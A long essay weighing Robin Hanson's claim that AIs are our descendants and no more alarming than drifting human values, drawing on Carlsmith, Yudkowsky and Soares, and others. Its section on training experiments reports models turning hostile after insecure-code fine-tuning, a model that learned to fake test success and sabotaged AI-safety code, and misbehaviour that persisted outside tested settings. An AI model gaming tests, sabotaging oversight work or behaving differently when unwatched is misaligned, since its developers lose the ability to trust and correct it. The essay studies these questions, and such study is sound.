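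Some people told Hanson that AIs would change faster than other descendants, or have more pliable desires. He answered that human culture also makes people quite pliable, and that non-AI value change should be fast too. He was not sure why he should care about clock time, and cared instead about how much the creatures had experienced. His answer on speed is reasonable if the question is whether the distant future will be good, since a thousand generations of drift may produce the same values whether they take a century or 20,000 years. But a living person has reason to care about clock time, because it determines whether she will meet the descendants who have drifted. Hanson's own conclusion that unaligned descendants may overlap with us also depends on clock time.

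Hanson takes fear of the future seriously. In Quillette, he considers that we may only have been lucky with past changes, and says that a plan to stop changing, or to allow only changes with wide approval, may be worth considering. His later writing is gloomier. *Old Folks See Culture Change* lists changes he has seen in his own life, including declines in religion and patriotism, new norms of marriage and parenting, and much greater acceptance of homosexuality. He argues that most possible cultures are harsh and dysfunctional, and that ours is moving, without a plan or a map, away from one that worked. He objects that AI doomers treat a general problem as a problem with AI.

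### Vivid futures and bans

Hanson has spent four decades among futurists, and he reports that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They seldom try to prevent it, because they assume it is science fiction. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, and that progress owes a good deal to their ignorance. ChatGPT let many people see a strange future all at once. He worries that the world may vote to stop this change, and then the next one, until progress ends.

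His main example is nuclear power. He says that the public of fifty years ago saw a nuclear future unusually vividly and "basically voted no". Voters in some countries did. Austrians voted narrowly in 1978 against opening a completed nuclear plant. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, but that was a year after the Chernobyl disaster, so they were reacting to an accident as well as to a vision of the future. Californians, though, rejected a measure that would have restricted nuclear plants by about two to one in 1976, and France built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity. High construction costs also did much to stop the United States from building plants.

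His other example, human genetic engineering, fits better in one respect, because many countries banned making babies from edited embryos before the technique had harmed anyone. But legislators and scientists were largely responsible for these bans, and few countries held popular votes on them. People in the 1970s also had a vivid picture of "test-tube babies", yet in vitro fertilisation became ordinary medicine.

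Both examples come from technologies that societies restricted, so they cannot show how often vivid pictures of the future lead to bans. In 1939 millions of visitors to the New York World's Fair saw a huge model of an America full of motorways, and they and their children went on to build those motorways. The open letter of March 2023 is a more direct test. Its supporters described a frightening AI future to a public that had just begun talking to chatbots, and no government imposed the six-month pause they asked for.

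## Whether AIs would differ from us more than future humans would

Even if human values change as much as Hanson expects, AIs might still turn out worse. His conclusion therefore depends on the parity premise, and Carlsmith sets out what Hanson has to show to defend it. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and take property, and more likely to have values that would leave the future worth almost nothing. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

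Either claim could be true without the other. AIs might buy up the world legally, let the last humans live out their lives in comfort, and then fill the galaxy with warehouses. Or they might kill everyone and then build a civilisation full of music and friendship.

Carlsmith adds that fear of someone different need not be prejudice. If Bob likes to murder people, parents have good reason to keep their babies away from him. Carlsmith also notes that Yudkowsky and those who share his fears do not mind that AIs run on silicon, and would generally be willing to care about the welfare of an AI that could feel. So a dislike of machines cannot explain their fear, and Hanson has to show that their beliefs about AIs are false.

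Hanson also draws psychological evidence from more than a dozen conversations about AI that he recorded in 2023 with people of many opinions. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he says he thinks the best single explanation of their disagreement is how strongly each person sides with humans against AIs. Those who side with humans most strongly also tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at organising a revolt, and to believe that human goodwill keeps the peace today. Hanson finds it puzzling that these opinions go together unless partiality toward humans lies behind them.

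A single factual belief could also link them. Someone who thinks developers have little control over what an AI wants will expect it to be selfish and deceitful, even if they feel no special loyalty to humans. Hanson accepts that cause can run in both directions, and his evidence is his own impressions of his guests. He also says that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him less horrified than most people by strange styles of thought.

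### Violence and the law

Hanson expects AIs to be about as law-abiding as people. In Quillette he writes that designers will make them "think and act roughly like humans", because AIs will have to fit into roles that people now fill. A hospital that wants an AI receptionist will buy one that behaves like a good receptionist. If he is right that people obey the law mainly from fear of punishment and reprisal, AIs with no moral feelings could be safe to live alongside as long as someone could punish them.

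To test this, suppose there is no AI. In 2090, after decades of very fast cultural change, people in their thirties want everyone over seventy dead. They feel about the old roughly as people today feel about wasps, and they hide this until they run the army and the courts. Hanson considers something like this possible, writing in Overcoming Bias that descendants with different values might mislead earlier generations about their intentions, then take their property and perhaps kill them.

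The old would be right to fear these people, and nobody would call that fear prejudice against the young. Fear of an AI with the same plan would be just as reasonable. The case supports Hanson on one point, since being human would not make this generation safe. But it doesn't show how likely such a generation is compared with AIs that want the same thing.

Young adults have always been strong enough to kill their elders, but they have seldom tried. In Beijing in August and September 1966, Red Guards, most of them students, killed more than 1,700 people, including teachers. Some Red Guards denounced their own parents. But Mao Zedong, who was 72, had encouraged them, and they targeted supposed class enemies, not the old in general.

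Fear of the law is only one possible reason such attacks are rare. Most young adults love someone old and expect to grow old themselves, so Hanson's example of workers and retirees cannot show how much the law does to prevent them. A better test is a case in which the stronger group had no such ties to the weaker one.

British settlers in Tasmania in the 1820s had few such ties. The colonial government held that Aboriginal Tasmanians were British subjects protected by law, but the courts almost never punished settlers who killed them. By the mid-1830s, violence and disease had reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred.

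Carlsmith's objection about hard power, the physical means of forcing others to obey, concerns a similar imbalance between AIs and humans. The settlers were human, so their conduct does not show that AIs would be worse than people in the same position, but it does suggest that the law may achieve little without affection or the prospect of changing places. A future human generation would probably keep some of those ties with its elders, who would be its parents and grandparents. AIs would have such ties only if their developers managed to create them.

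Hanson's own forecast complicates his case. He expects early AIs to share many human values and habits, and their values to drift along with ours while AIs remain a minority of the economy. After AIs come to dominate it, he thinks their values will keep drifting with less influence from humans. On this forecast, AIs would become less like us as they gained the power to do more damage.

### A human core

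Another defence of the fear is that human values can change only so far, because part of them is fixed. Hanson argued about this with the AI researcher Katja Grace in one of his recorded conversations. The wording below comes partly from a paraphrase by the game designer Frank Lantz in *Tales from the Drift Wars*.

Grace said it would be bad if the long-term future went mostly to value systems that produced nothing she thought good. Hanson answered that values concerning gender, family, work and religion had already changed enormously. Grace suggested that people had mostly changed their means to their ends, and that core values such as experiencing happiness had changed much less. Hanson said that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. Grace also said that AIs could have any values at all, while biology keeps humans within limits. Hanson answered with his point about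 human plasticity.

She enjoys broccoli, for example, and would not mind if her tastes changed, but she would mind losing the wish to eat food she likes. Asked for an example of a change that worried her, she imagined AIs that only wanted to make profits. Hanson said that people already want profits. Grace thought people wanted them as a means to something else, such as having others like them. Hanson replied that AIs would probably want others to like them too. He added that people cannot tell which of their own goals are the basic ones. Someone may want money in order to be popular, or popularity in order to make money, and not know which. Grace agreed. Hanson asked how, in that case, anyone could tell that an AI had the wrong basic values.

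This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have a list of the core human values, but people can have basic values without being able to list them. A widower may not know whether he goes to church for the faith or the company, and still be sure that he does not want a machine to go in his place. Grace similarly replied that a world where nothing happened except a number growing in a ledger would lack what she cared about, even though she was not sure what that was.

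Hanson asked Grace whether she would be horrified to learn that a desire for status already explained most of her behaviour. She said the difference was experience, since a person who enjoys something is better than a process that increases a number without feeling anything. Hanson thought experience would be cheap to provide. If customers cared whether AIs were conscious, firms would sell conscious ones, and he guessed that people would pay at least 5% more for a cook or chauffeur who had experiences. Grace suspected that many people would prefer one who had none.

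If Grace is right about the customers, competition would remove what she values most from AIs. Hanson relies on the same competition to make AIs resemble us. Buyers reward the traits they notice and like, which may include politeness and a sense of humour, but they cannot directly check whether an AI is conscious.

Hanson also doubted that people could say what they wanted to preserve. A listener might accept losing one song if hip hop survived, losing hip hop if music survived, or even losing music if people enjoyed something equally complex and skilful. He saw no principle for where to stop. Grace answered that people have reason to preserve whatever they do value.

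The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that human values do stay within limits. He told Hanson he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, though he does not share them, and he thought the same of most past human civilisations. He attributed this to particular features of biological humans. If he is right, random change among humans may keep leading to worlds that people today would find tolerable, but that gives no reason to expect the same of AIs.

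Some readers of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias made related objections. One wrote that Hanson places everybody on a single line from "us" to "them", when the worry is that possible AIs vary in far more directions than humans do. Another thought that Hanson imagines AIs with values unlike ours, while his opponents may be imagining something with no values at all, such as automated factories that keep building cars after the people are gone.

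The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered some support for Hanson's case in a conversation with him. Aaronson said that what matters is the distribution of values in the AIs people are likely to create, and that today's AIs learn from humanity's collective output. The size of the space of possible minds matters little if developers only ever create minds from a small part of it. Whether they can keep to that part depends on the effects of training.

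### What training does to a mind

Hanson compares training an AI to raising a child. In Lantz's paraphrase, adults put the young in situations where they have to act as though they share adult values, until eventually they do. Hanson sees no reason why the same would not happen with AIs, since firms have to make AIs act that way to sell them. In Quillette he says that people are already giving AIs tendencies to express and value laughter, friendship, law and liberty, among other things.

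Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the human economy will have values like ours. A con artist, for example, can fit in very well without sharing his victims' values.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the comparison with children in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI in a kindergarten would not respond as a child does, because its design and origin are so different. They regard children's inborn capacity for empathy as an accident of evolution that training is unlikely to repeat. They also distinguish imitating a trait from having it. A language model learns to predict the writing of many people, which they argue takes different machinery from being any one of them. In the same way, a novelist can write a convincing miser without caring about money.

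They grant that human data makes human-like concerns more likely, but not by enough. They compare this with monkeys at typewriters who only have to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with someone correcting the typing errors. The monkeys' chances are astronomically better than if they had to type the whole play without help, though still hopeless. However, they assume much of what the comparison is meant to support. Monkeys type at random, while developers repeatedly adjust an AI towards the behaviour they want, so the odds may be nothing like the monkeys'.

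Yudkowsky and Soares expect that behaviour to be a poor guide to what an AI will do with more freedom. They say on the site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a barn painter will not generally stay one forever, and that odd behaviour now at the fringes is likely to become prominent. A poor man's spending tells us little about what he would buy with a billion dollars, and an AI's conduct under supervision may likewise tell us little about what it would do unsupervised.

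Christiano has suggested that AI training is more like animal breeding than natural selection, because developers can shape it deliberately. In a reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argued that humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. He thought the method might fail only at abilities far beyond ours. But he began the same essay by saying that powerful AIs have a good chance of disempowering humanity irreversibly.

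The philosopher Maarten Boudry counts an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. By that test, he says, AIs are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. People do still make those decisions, but AIs do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The more of that work they do without close supervision, the closer they come to being only partly domesticated, as cats are.

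Breeders also get traits they did not select for, as when they bred bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. They could see the problem and could have bred it out if they had cared enough. A flaw in an AI is harder to remove if it appears only in situations its developers never tried.

Lieder, who argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, thinks developers could foresee many such flaws and keep AIs away from the situations that trigger them, much as governments ban addictive drugs that imitate natural rewards. Grunewald replied that Lieder's theory might let developers predict that failures will happen, but not which ones.

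### Experiments on trained conduct

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant writes code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no hostile or harmful answers. In a later version of the work, which *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached 50% in some cases.

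The effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but showed no wider change. Other researchers whom the team consulted before publication had not expected the main result, and their surprise supports Grunewald. But an explanation that soon followed partly supports Hanson and Aaronson.

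In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the models. They found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger with the bad training. In ordinary text, the same pattern was strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it improved a badly trained one. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. The models seem to have learned something like "play the villain", using what they had learned about villains from human writing. So AIs do generalise through human ideas, including bad ones.

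The extra training in both studies was deliberately bad. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) came closer to ordinary conditions. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test report success when the code had failed. Then they trained it on the kind of tasks Anthropic really used, where such cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

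After the usual remedy, safety training on chat-style questions, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It cheated as often as before, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. As with the computer security class, the model's character depended on what the behaviour seemed to mean.

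Hanson expects firms to catch problems like these by testing AIs in unusual situations, and the researchers in these experiments did. But the chat results show how a firm could train away the bad behaviour in the situations it tests but not in others. How much this matters depends on how closely the tests resemble the work AIs later do.

The experiments also weaken Hanson's claim that AIs are not much more pliable than people. Some models began calling for the enslavement of humanity after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and a few hundred good examples reversed the change. A human programmer's values would not shift that easily in either direction. The ease of correction supports the view that AIs would differ from us no more than future humans would, as long as someone is watching and wants to correct the AI. None of these models had real power, so the experiments cannot settle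 whether a much more capable AI would keep the values its developers gave it.

### An AI that shares our stated values

Suppose a trained AI passes every test anyone can write down. It agrees that suffering is bad, that people should run their own lives and that promises matter, and it answers moral questions better than most philosophers. But it doesn't have the reactions that go with these values in people. It never gets bored or embarrassed, and a scream gives it information without distressing it.

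Suppose this AI runs a nursing home, with instructions to keep the residents safe, calm and free of pain. It finds that a mild sedative achieves all three, and the residents sign the consent forms. A nurse who walked through the silent day room would feel that something had gone wrong before she could say which value was at stake. The AI has no such feeling, and it has followed every instruction.

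Hanson could reply that relatives would complain, and the home would change the AI or lose customers. He could add that human managers have overused sedatives to keep residents quiet, so having the right reactions does not guarantee good conduct. Both replies are fair, but they depend on people outside the home who still have those reactions and enough power to act on them. If AIs of the same kind also ran the inspectorate and the courts, complaints might not change anything.

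In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more extreme case, in which a superintelligence has every human value except a liking for novelty, so it gives the world the same best day over and over. They do not expect this to happen, because engineers who could get everything else right would almost surely be able to stop the AI before they had finished. They use it to argue that a mind could share most of our desires and still cause a catastrophe. The example only works if one AI controls everything. With many AIs, a flaw in one might not matter much, unless they all had the same flaw from being trained the same way.

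Sharing human reactions may matter less for safety. Carlsmith returned to the subject in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, where he compares AIs with strange motives to image-recognition systems. These systems make mistakes no human would make, yet they can be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. An AI with alien motives might be reliable in the same way. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to count on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down chances to gain power over us.

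An AI like the one in the nursing home could therefore obey the law for centuries and still leave a future that Grace would find empty. Hanson is less worried. The standard example of a worthless future is a universe that an AI has turned into paperclips. According to Lantz, Hanson calls this a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary setting would promote. When Mowshowitz pressed him, Hanson said vast uniformity would disappoint him but many complex interacting parts would look interesting. Carlsmith doubts that variety is enough, and asks whether a diverse ecosystem of office supplies would be much better than paperclips alone.

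## Whether AIs count as our descendants

The parity premise only compares AIs with future humans. In August 2023 Hanson went further, writing in Quillette that future human-level AIs are our descendants, and he meant this literally. Evolution has made people wary of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside them. Hanson thinks people who fear AI are applying that wariness to their own offspring.

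### The argument from cultural genes

The argument has six steps:

1. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you code for your own behaviour and that of your descendants.
2. Through most of the history of life, DNA held nearly all the genes in this sense, but in humans culture has held the larger share for ten thousand years or more.
3. People are giving AIs this culture, and AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to hand it on.
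4. AIs will therefore pass on our genes, which makes them our descendants.
5. Natural selection favours instincts to favour one's descendants, even very different ones.
6. An instinct to fight AIs because they are strange is therefore an evolutionary mistake.

Biologists normally use "gene" for a stretch of DNA. In Hanson's sense, a lullaby that a woman learned from her mother and sings to her own baby is also a gene, and so is a habit of saving money.

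The second step has some support from researchers. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue that culture is overtaking genetics as the main force in human evolution, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Genes take a back seat as culture drives human evolution forward* (2025). Their main reason is that people can copy a useful farming method or legal code from one another long before genes could solve the same problem. But they think humanity is in the middle of this transition, while Hanson thinks culture took the lead thousands of years ago. A chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2010) adds that modern societies are probably still causing genetic change. Faster cultural change also does not show that most of what shapes behaviour is cultural. To show that, Hanson would need a common measure for things as different as a fear of heights and a knowledge of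 Portuguese. His argument could still work if culture is only a large part of what people pass on, because AIs would still inherit that part.

Some critics replied that AIs can be descendants only metaphorically, because they have no DNA. Hanson answered them in a later post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* He says that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, and that evolution through DNA is one special case. In the general theory, some things tend to cause similar things in the future, which have the same tendency. Such things spread, and the later ones are descendants of the earlier ones. A thing can have descendants by lasting, by making other things more like itself, or by creating new things like itself.

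Hanson accepts that his definition of descendants has odd results. If you kick pebbles and they knock other pebbles the same way, the moving pebbles are technically your descendants, though poor ones, because they share few features with you and soon stop. A computer virus is a better descendant if it can change as it copies itself. If you write a novel and other authors imitate it, they and their novels are your descendants too. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants and are most likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these standards.

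This ranking answers the objection that Hanson's definition counts every cultural product as a descendant. He agrees that it does, but denies that all descendants matter equally. However, if even a pebble can be a descendant, then being one has no bearing on how anyone should treat something, which depends entirely on the ranking. One of Hanson's own standards for the ranking is how much harm a descendant does to the others. Someone who expects AIs to kill everyone's children can therefore accept all his definitions and still rank AIs at the bottom.

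The definition also weakens his complaint that people wrongly favour their own generation over later ones. Under it, a thing that lasts counts as its own descendant, because its future version is a similar future thing, so people who try to stay alive are looking after some of their descendants.

How well AI development fits the theory may also be a matter of degree. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. They also conclude that there is no compelling case that natural selection would give AIs the drives for dominance that evolved creatures have, which Hanson may welcome. But if the process that produces AIs is only partly Darwinian, AIs are only partly "descendants" in his technical sense.

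### Moravec, Minsky and "mind children"

Hanson credits the phrase "mind children" to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Moravec used the phrase as the title of his book *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988). He had written in 1987 that machines would grow into something "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants", as Wright (2026) reports in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*.

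The book contains most of Hanson's argument. Moravec compares the machines of his day to newborns that need a parent's constant attention. He says humans were at first defined almost wholly by their DNA and now also depend on a growing stock of knowledge held in brains, libraries and computers. This culture still needs living people to maintain it, but machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without humans. Moravec calls this a "genetic takeover". According to *Memetic Takeover*, he took the term from a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith, who argued that such takeovers had already happened several times on Earth.

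Moravec welcomed this future, but he expected humans and machines to compete. He wrote that DNA would lose an evolutionary race to "a new kind of competition", and that humans' artificial progeny would usurp them. Hanson also treats AIs as descendants, but he leaves out the usurping because his main point is that AIs are not competitors.

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered the title question "Yes, but they will be our children." He thought it made little sense to talk of "us" and "them", and preferred Moravec's phrase, because he expected people to become machines gradually. They would replace worn-out organs with artificial ones, then add devices to their brains, and finally replace every part of the brain. In this way, he wrote, "we'll be making ourselves into machines." A person who changed like this would still have a past, a family and a name, and her daughter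 would still recognise her.

The AIs that companies train have no such connection with anybody. Hughes (2026) bases an argument on this difference in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*. He has defended human enhancement for decades, and he thinks a woman with a brain implant for dementia is still somebody's daughter, who votes, pays taxes and grieves. He regards AIs as much more alien, because possible machine minds vary far more than mammal minds have. Minsky also used "mind-children" for minds that people would design from scratch, which might think a million times faster than we do. He wondered what these minds should know, how many we should make and who should decide. Minsky's reason for dropping the distinction between us and them applies to people who become machines, but not obviously to minds designed from scratch.

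### Earth and space

Hanson offers an analogy for readers who still see AIs as rivals. He imagines someone who notices that Earth now dominates space, but that space is much bigger and would dominate Earth if people moved there. This person worries that the people in space might even kill everyone on Earth, and concludes that nobody should be allowed to leave, to be safe.

Hanson thinks it is a mistake to take sides too early. Once people live both on Earth and in space, it might make sense for each group to promote its own side. Before anyone has left, there are no space people to be hostile to, and those who will live in space are as much our descendants as those who will stay on Earth. Similarly, he says, humans are one kind of mind among a vast number of possible kinds, and AIs are descendants who will spread out into the other kinds.

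Hanson is right, at least, that a woman voting on the first ship to Mars has no reason to care less about a great-grandchild there than about one in Lima merely because Mars is strange.

But she might have evidence that the colonists would bombard the Earth. She could then vote against the ship to protect her great-grandchild in Lima, without any prejudice against Martians. Suppose she would have ten descendants if nobody left, and the ship would add a thousand in space, who would kill those ten. She would have 990 more descendants if the ship left, but very few great-grandmothers would choose on that basis. The analogy shows that the colonists' strangeness is a bad reason to stop the ship, but it doesn't show that they pose no danger.

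Families also have a different stake in the two cases, because any family on Earth might have a child who emigrates to space, but none can send a child to live as an AI unless brain emulation becomes possible. Hanson briefly allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space. If the same exception is applied to AI, it covers nearly everyone who thinks of descendants as children and grandchildren.

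Hanson could reply that people's cultural descendants are also personal, but AIs do not inherit equally from everybody. A woman in a mountain village whose language has two thousand speakers and no books may pass on her stories and her way of planting yams to her grandchildren, but an AI trained mostly on English text inherits almost nothing from her. It may inherit a great deal from a childless novelist in London. The staff of a few companies then decide which of the inherited traits to strengthen. So AIs may be close relatives of the novelist and of those companies, but very distant relatives of the woman.

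Moravec used real space in the opposite way, to keep dangerous descendants at a distance. In a talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), he proposed that robots on Earth should have no vote and that their makers should build obedience to the law into them. He thought superintelligence that improved itself without limit was "too dangerous for Earth" and should grow elsewhere. Humans who wanted to become such beings would have to give up their legal standing as humans and their right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home in space. Even there, he expected beings that kept up with change to eat those that did not, and he thought this might often happen to humans who left Earth too late. He also suggested the laws built into robot companies might require them to help defend the planet.

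### Which lineage selection favours

*Are AIs really our descendants?*, a 2024 post on a blog about cultural evolution, objects that Hanson conflates genetic and cultural inheritance. AIs will probably inherit our culture but not our DNA. A trait that spreads one may harm the other, so asking what favours "our descendants" makes no sense without specifying the kind of inheritance. The post argues that people who protest that AIs might replace their families are not making an evolutionary mistake, because their DNA is losing out. It adds that by Hanson's broad standard even the gut bacteria we excrete would be descendants.

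Cuckoos show why it matters who counts as a descendant. A cuckoo lays its egg in a reed warbler's nest, and the chick pushes the warbler's own eggs out. Warblers that throw out odd-looking eggs leave more young, so in this case selection favours rejecting what looks foreign. An AI resembles the cuckoo if we count DNA, but the warbler's own chick if we count culture. Hanson answers that DNA was only ever a temporary way of encoding behaviour. That may be a good forecast of what will last, but it gives people, whose instincts come partly from DNA, no obvious reason to favour whatever replaces it.

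Even if selection clearly favoured care for AIs, it would not follow that people ought to care for them. Selection favours people who raise as many surviving children as possible, yet most couples who use contraception do not think they are making a mistake. Hanson himself finds it disturbing that future people may value having descendants above everything else, so he cannot easily hold people today to that standard.

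Hanson may mean only that fear of AI is weak evidence of danger when it is left over from old fears of rival tribes. That is fair, but it doesn't apply to fears based on how trained models have behaved.

### Kinship as a reason to care

Adoption partly supports Hanson's case, because adoptive parents love children who carry none of their DNA. But they would also risk their lives for a newly adopted baby, who has not inherited any of their culture either, and they will usually go on loving her if she grows up to reject their religion and politics. They love her because they took her in and she needs them, not because of what she passes on. No one has to feel that way about an AI merely because it learned from human writing.

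Teachers and disciples fit Hanson's argument better. Celibate monks have kept their orders going for centuries by teaching novices, and an old monk may care more about his best pupil than about his nephews. This is a real line of cultural descent, and the people in it value it. The old monk would still want his pupil to be kind to the other monks. If the pupil poisoned him and then taught his doctrines faithfully for fifty years, the lineage would have done well, but nobody would say the old monk should have welcomed being killed.

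Authors care about their books too, but a book has no interests of its own, so they protect it for their own sake and their readers'. A corporation is more like an AI, since it can outlive its founder, act in the world and pass its habits on to new branches. Moravec noted that the law lets corporations own property and make contracts but gives them no right to life, so competitors may put them out of business and courts may dissolve them. A founder may grieve when her firm closes, but few people think she should have given up her children's home to save it.

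The hardest case for Hanson is a nation that destroys another and adopts its culture. In 146 BC a Roman army sacked the Greek city of Corinth, killed the men it found there and sold the women and children into slavery. Romans carried off Corinth's art, hired Greek tutors for their sons and modelled much of their literature on Greek books. By Hanson's definition they were very successful cultural descendants of the Greeks, but the Corinthians were still right to fight them. Hanson could reply that the Romans were rivals because they already existed, and he allows people to resist rivals. But many educated Romans were already learning Greek by then, so they were both rivals and descendants. Human-level AIs would also be both as soon as they existed.

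Kinship does not oblige anyone to give up their life. If a grown son starts putting poison in his parents' tea, they may lock him out and call the police, however much he takes after them. Hughes, who has argued for more than thirty years for widening the moral circle beyond humans, writes that admitting AIs does not require letting them murder or subjugate those already inside.

Hanson's argument mostly concerns AIs that do not exist yet, so a closer comparison may be a couple deciding when to have a child. If doctors told them that any child they conceived this year would probably kill its older sister, but that treatment might remove the danger, they would do nothing wrong by waiting. Hanson would answer that the danger from AI is far too small to justify waiting. He may be right about that probability, but the idea that AIs are our descendants does not support his estimate.

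## Whether to control the values of those who come after us

If Hanson is right about drift, the values of our human descendants would eventually differ from ours as much as any AI's would, and AIs would only get there sooner. He concludes that people should fear AI less, but they could equally conclude that they should worry more about their human descendants.

### Carlsmith's dilemma

Hanson accuses his opponents of a double standard because they accept that their human descendants will have strange values but object when AIs do. They could remove the double standard by accepting both or by worrying about both. Carlsmith explores the second option by supposing an extreme version of Hanson's forecast, in which human values drift, even without AI, until future people are as alien to us as an AI that wants only paperclips, and the world they create is worthless from our point of view. Carlsmith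 argues that, in that case, anyone who cares whether the future has value needs more control over it. The danger from human drift would not be a reason to worry less about AI.

Carlsmith is uneasy about this conclusion. He asks whether someone who tries to decide what future people will value is being "too-Stalin", and he thinks people who work on AI alignment should take that discomfort seriously. The dilemma is whether to accept a future that would horrify us or seek a kind of power that people have good reason to distrust.

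The first half of the dilemma matters only if the horror would last. The test is what we would value with full information and after careful thought. A Victorian bishop might be appalled by the idea of women priests but change his mind after a month of conversation. When Hanson reports that vivid descriptions of the future disturb people, he is describing first reactions. In Lantz's paraphrase, he even allows that people might come to approve of most strange futures if they had time to adapt. If so, there is less need to control our descendants' values. But drift in human values would then be much less alarming than the paperclip future, and Hanson could no longer use it to show that his opponents are inconsistent.

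### The ancient Greeks

Hanson's best-known argument against controlling our descendants' values is that we are glad our ancestors did not stop ours from changing. The ancient Greeks would have disliked much about the modern world, and it is good for us that they could not prevent it.

Carlsmith replies that almost anyone, whatever their values, would be glad that earlier people had not interfered with those values. If we mistakenly filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we had not interfered. So our gladness is not evidence either way about whether the Greeks should have interfered.

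He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make us more Greek. Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. If someone could have convinced him that he was wrong, then preventing the abolition of slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. On this traditional view of moral progress, the Greeks had good reason to leave later people free to form their own values, because those people worked out what the Greeks would have wanted if they had understood more.

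Hanson cannot easily use this defence, because he thinks reasoning has had little to do with how values change. In his conversation with Mowshowitz, he said people from the ancient world would be troubled that we no longer worship their gods or honour their family lines, that we talk back to our elders, and that we put romance before duty to the family. Mowshowitz thought most of them would change their minds. He said much ancient religion was a kind of trade, so a man who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would not mind stopping once he saw there were none. Hanson answered that people do not hold their attitudes to marriage, children, war and death for such practical reasons.

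Carlsmith's objection is hard to answer if Hanson is right about the Greeks. In that case, the Greeks lost something they valued even after careful thought, and we should expect the same if we follow their example.

Nobody can test whether people from the past would come to accept our values. Aaronson mentioned Rebecca Goldstein's novel *Plato at the Googleplex*, in which Plato visits the present and quickly accepts modern views on women and race. He found the speed implausible but thought that after a decade our world might seem ordinary to Plato. That would not show that Plato endorsed our values, because people get used to things they would not endorse on reflection. Someone from our time who lived in a rich Athenian household for ten years, for example, might stop noticing the slaves.

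Hanson observed that many people would expect Plato to come to share our views only because he is human, and would not expect the same of minds in general. He answered that AIs will start out on the same path as us. The Greek test therefore gives some support to letting human descendants go their own way. It gives the same support for AIs only if they would come to agree with us for the same reasons.

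### Steering and altering

Hanson often describes control as something done to a victim, as when he writes of AIs that people have enslaved or mind-controlled. Carlsmith thinks this confuses changing a being that already exists with choosing which being to create. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. You push it towards a different button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. You have brainwashed neither of them, because Sally never existed and Bill had his beliefs from the start.

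Steering decides which people or minds will exist, while altering changes one that already exists. If you steer toward Sally existing instead of Bill, she cannot complain that you overrode her wishes. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson asks why we shouldn't let our descendants choose what they become, as we do. But Sally and Bill cannot choose which of them will exist, so someone or something else has to decide.

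With humans, the two acts are harder to separate, because one generation influences the next mostly by bringing up children who are already alive. Parents who teach their daughter to keep her promises are shaping an existing person, and nobody calls it mind control. It would be different if they locked her in a room and played her recordings about promises until she stopped arguing. The method matters, and so does whether she can later question what she learned.

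AI developers influence a model's values both before and after it exists. Beforehand, they choose its training data and the conduct that training will reward. Retraining a model that people already use is closer to altering an existing mind, and if the model has interests of its own, Hanson's objection to mind control has some force. But developers cannot avoid influencing a model's values. A company that made no deliberate effort to shape them would still have chosen the text the model learned from.

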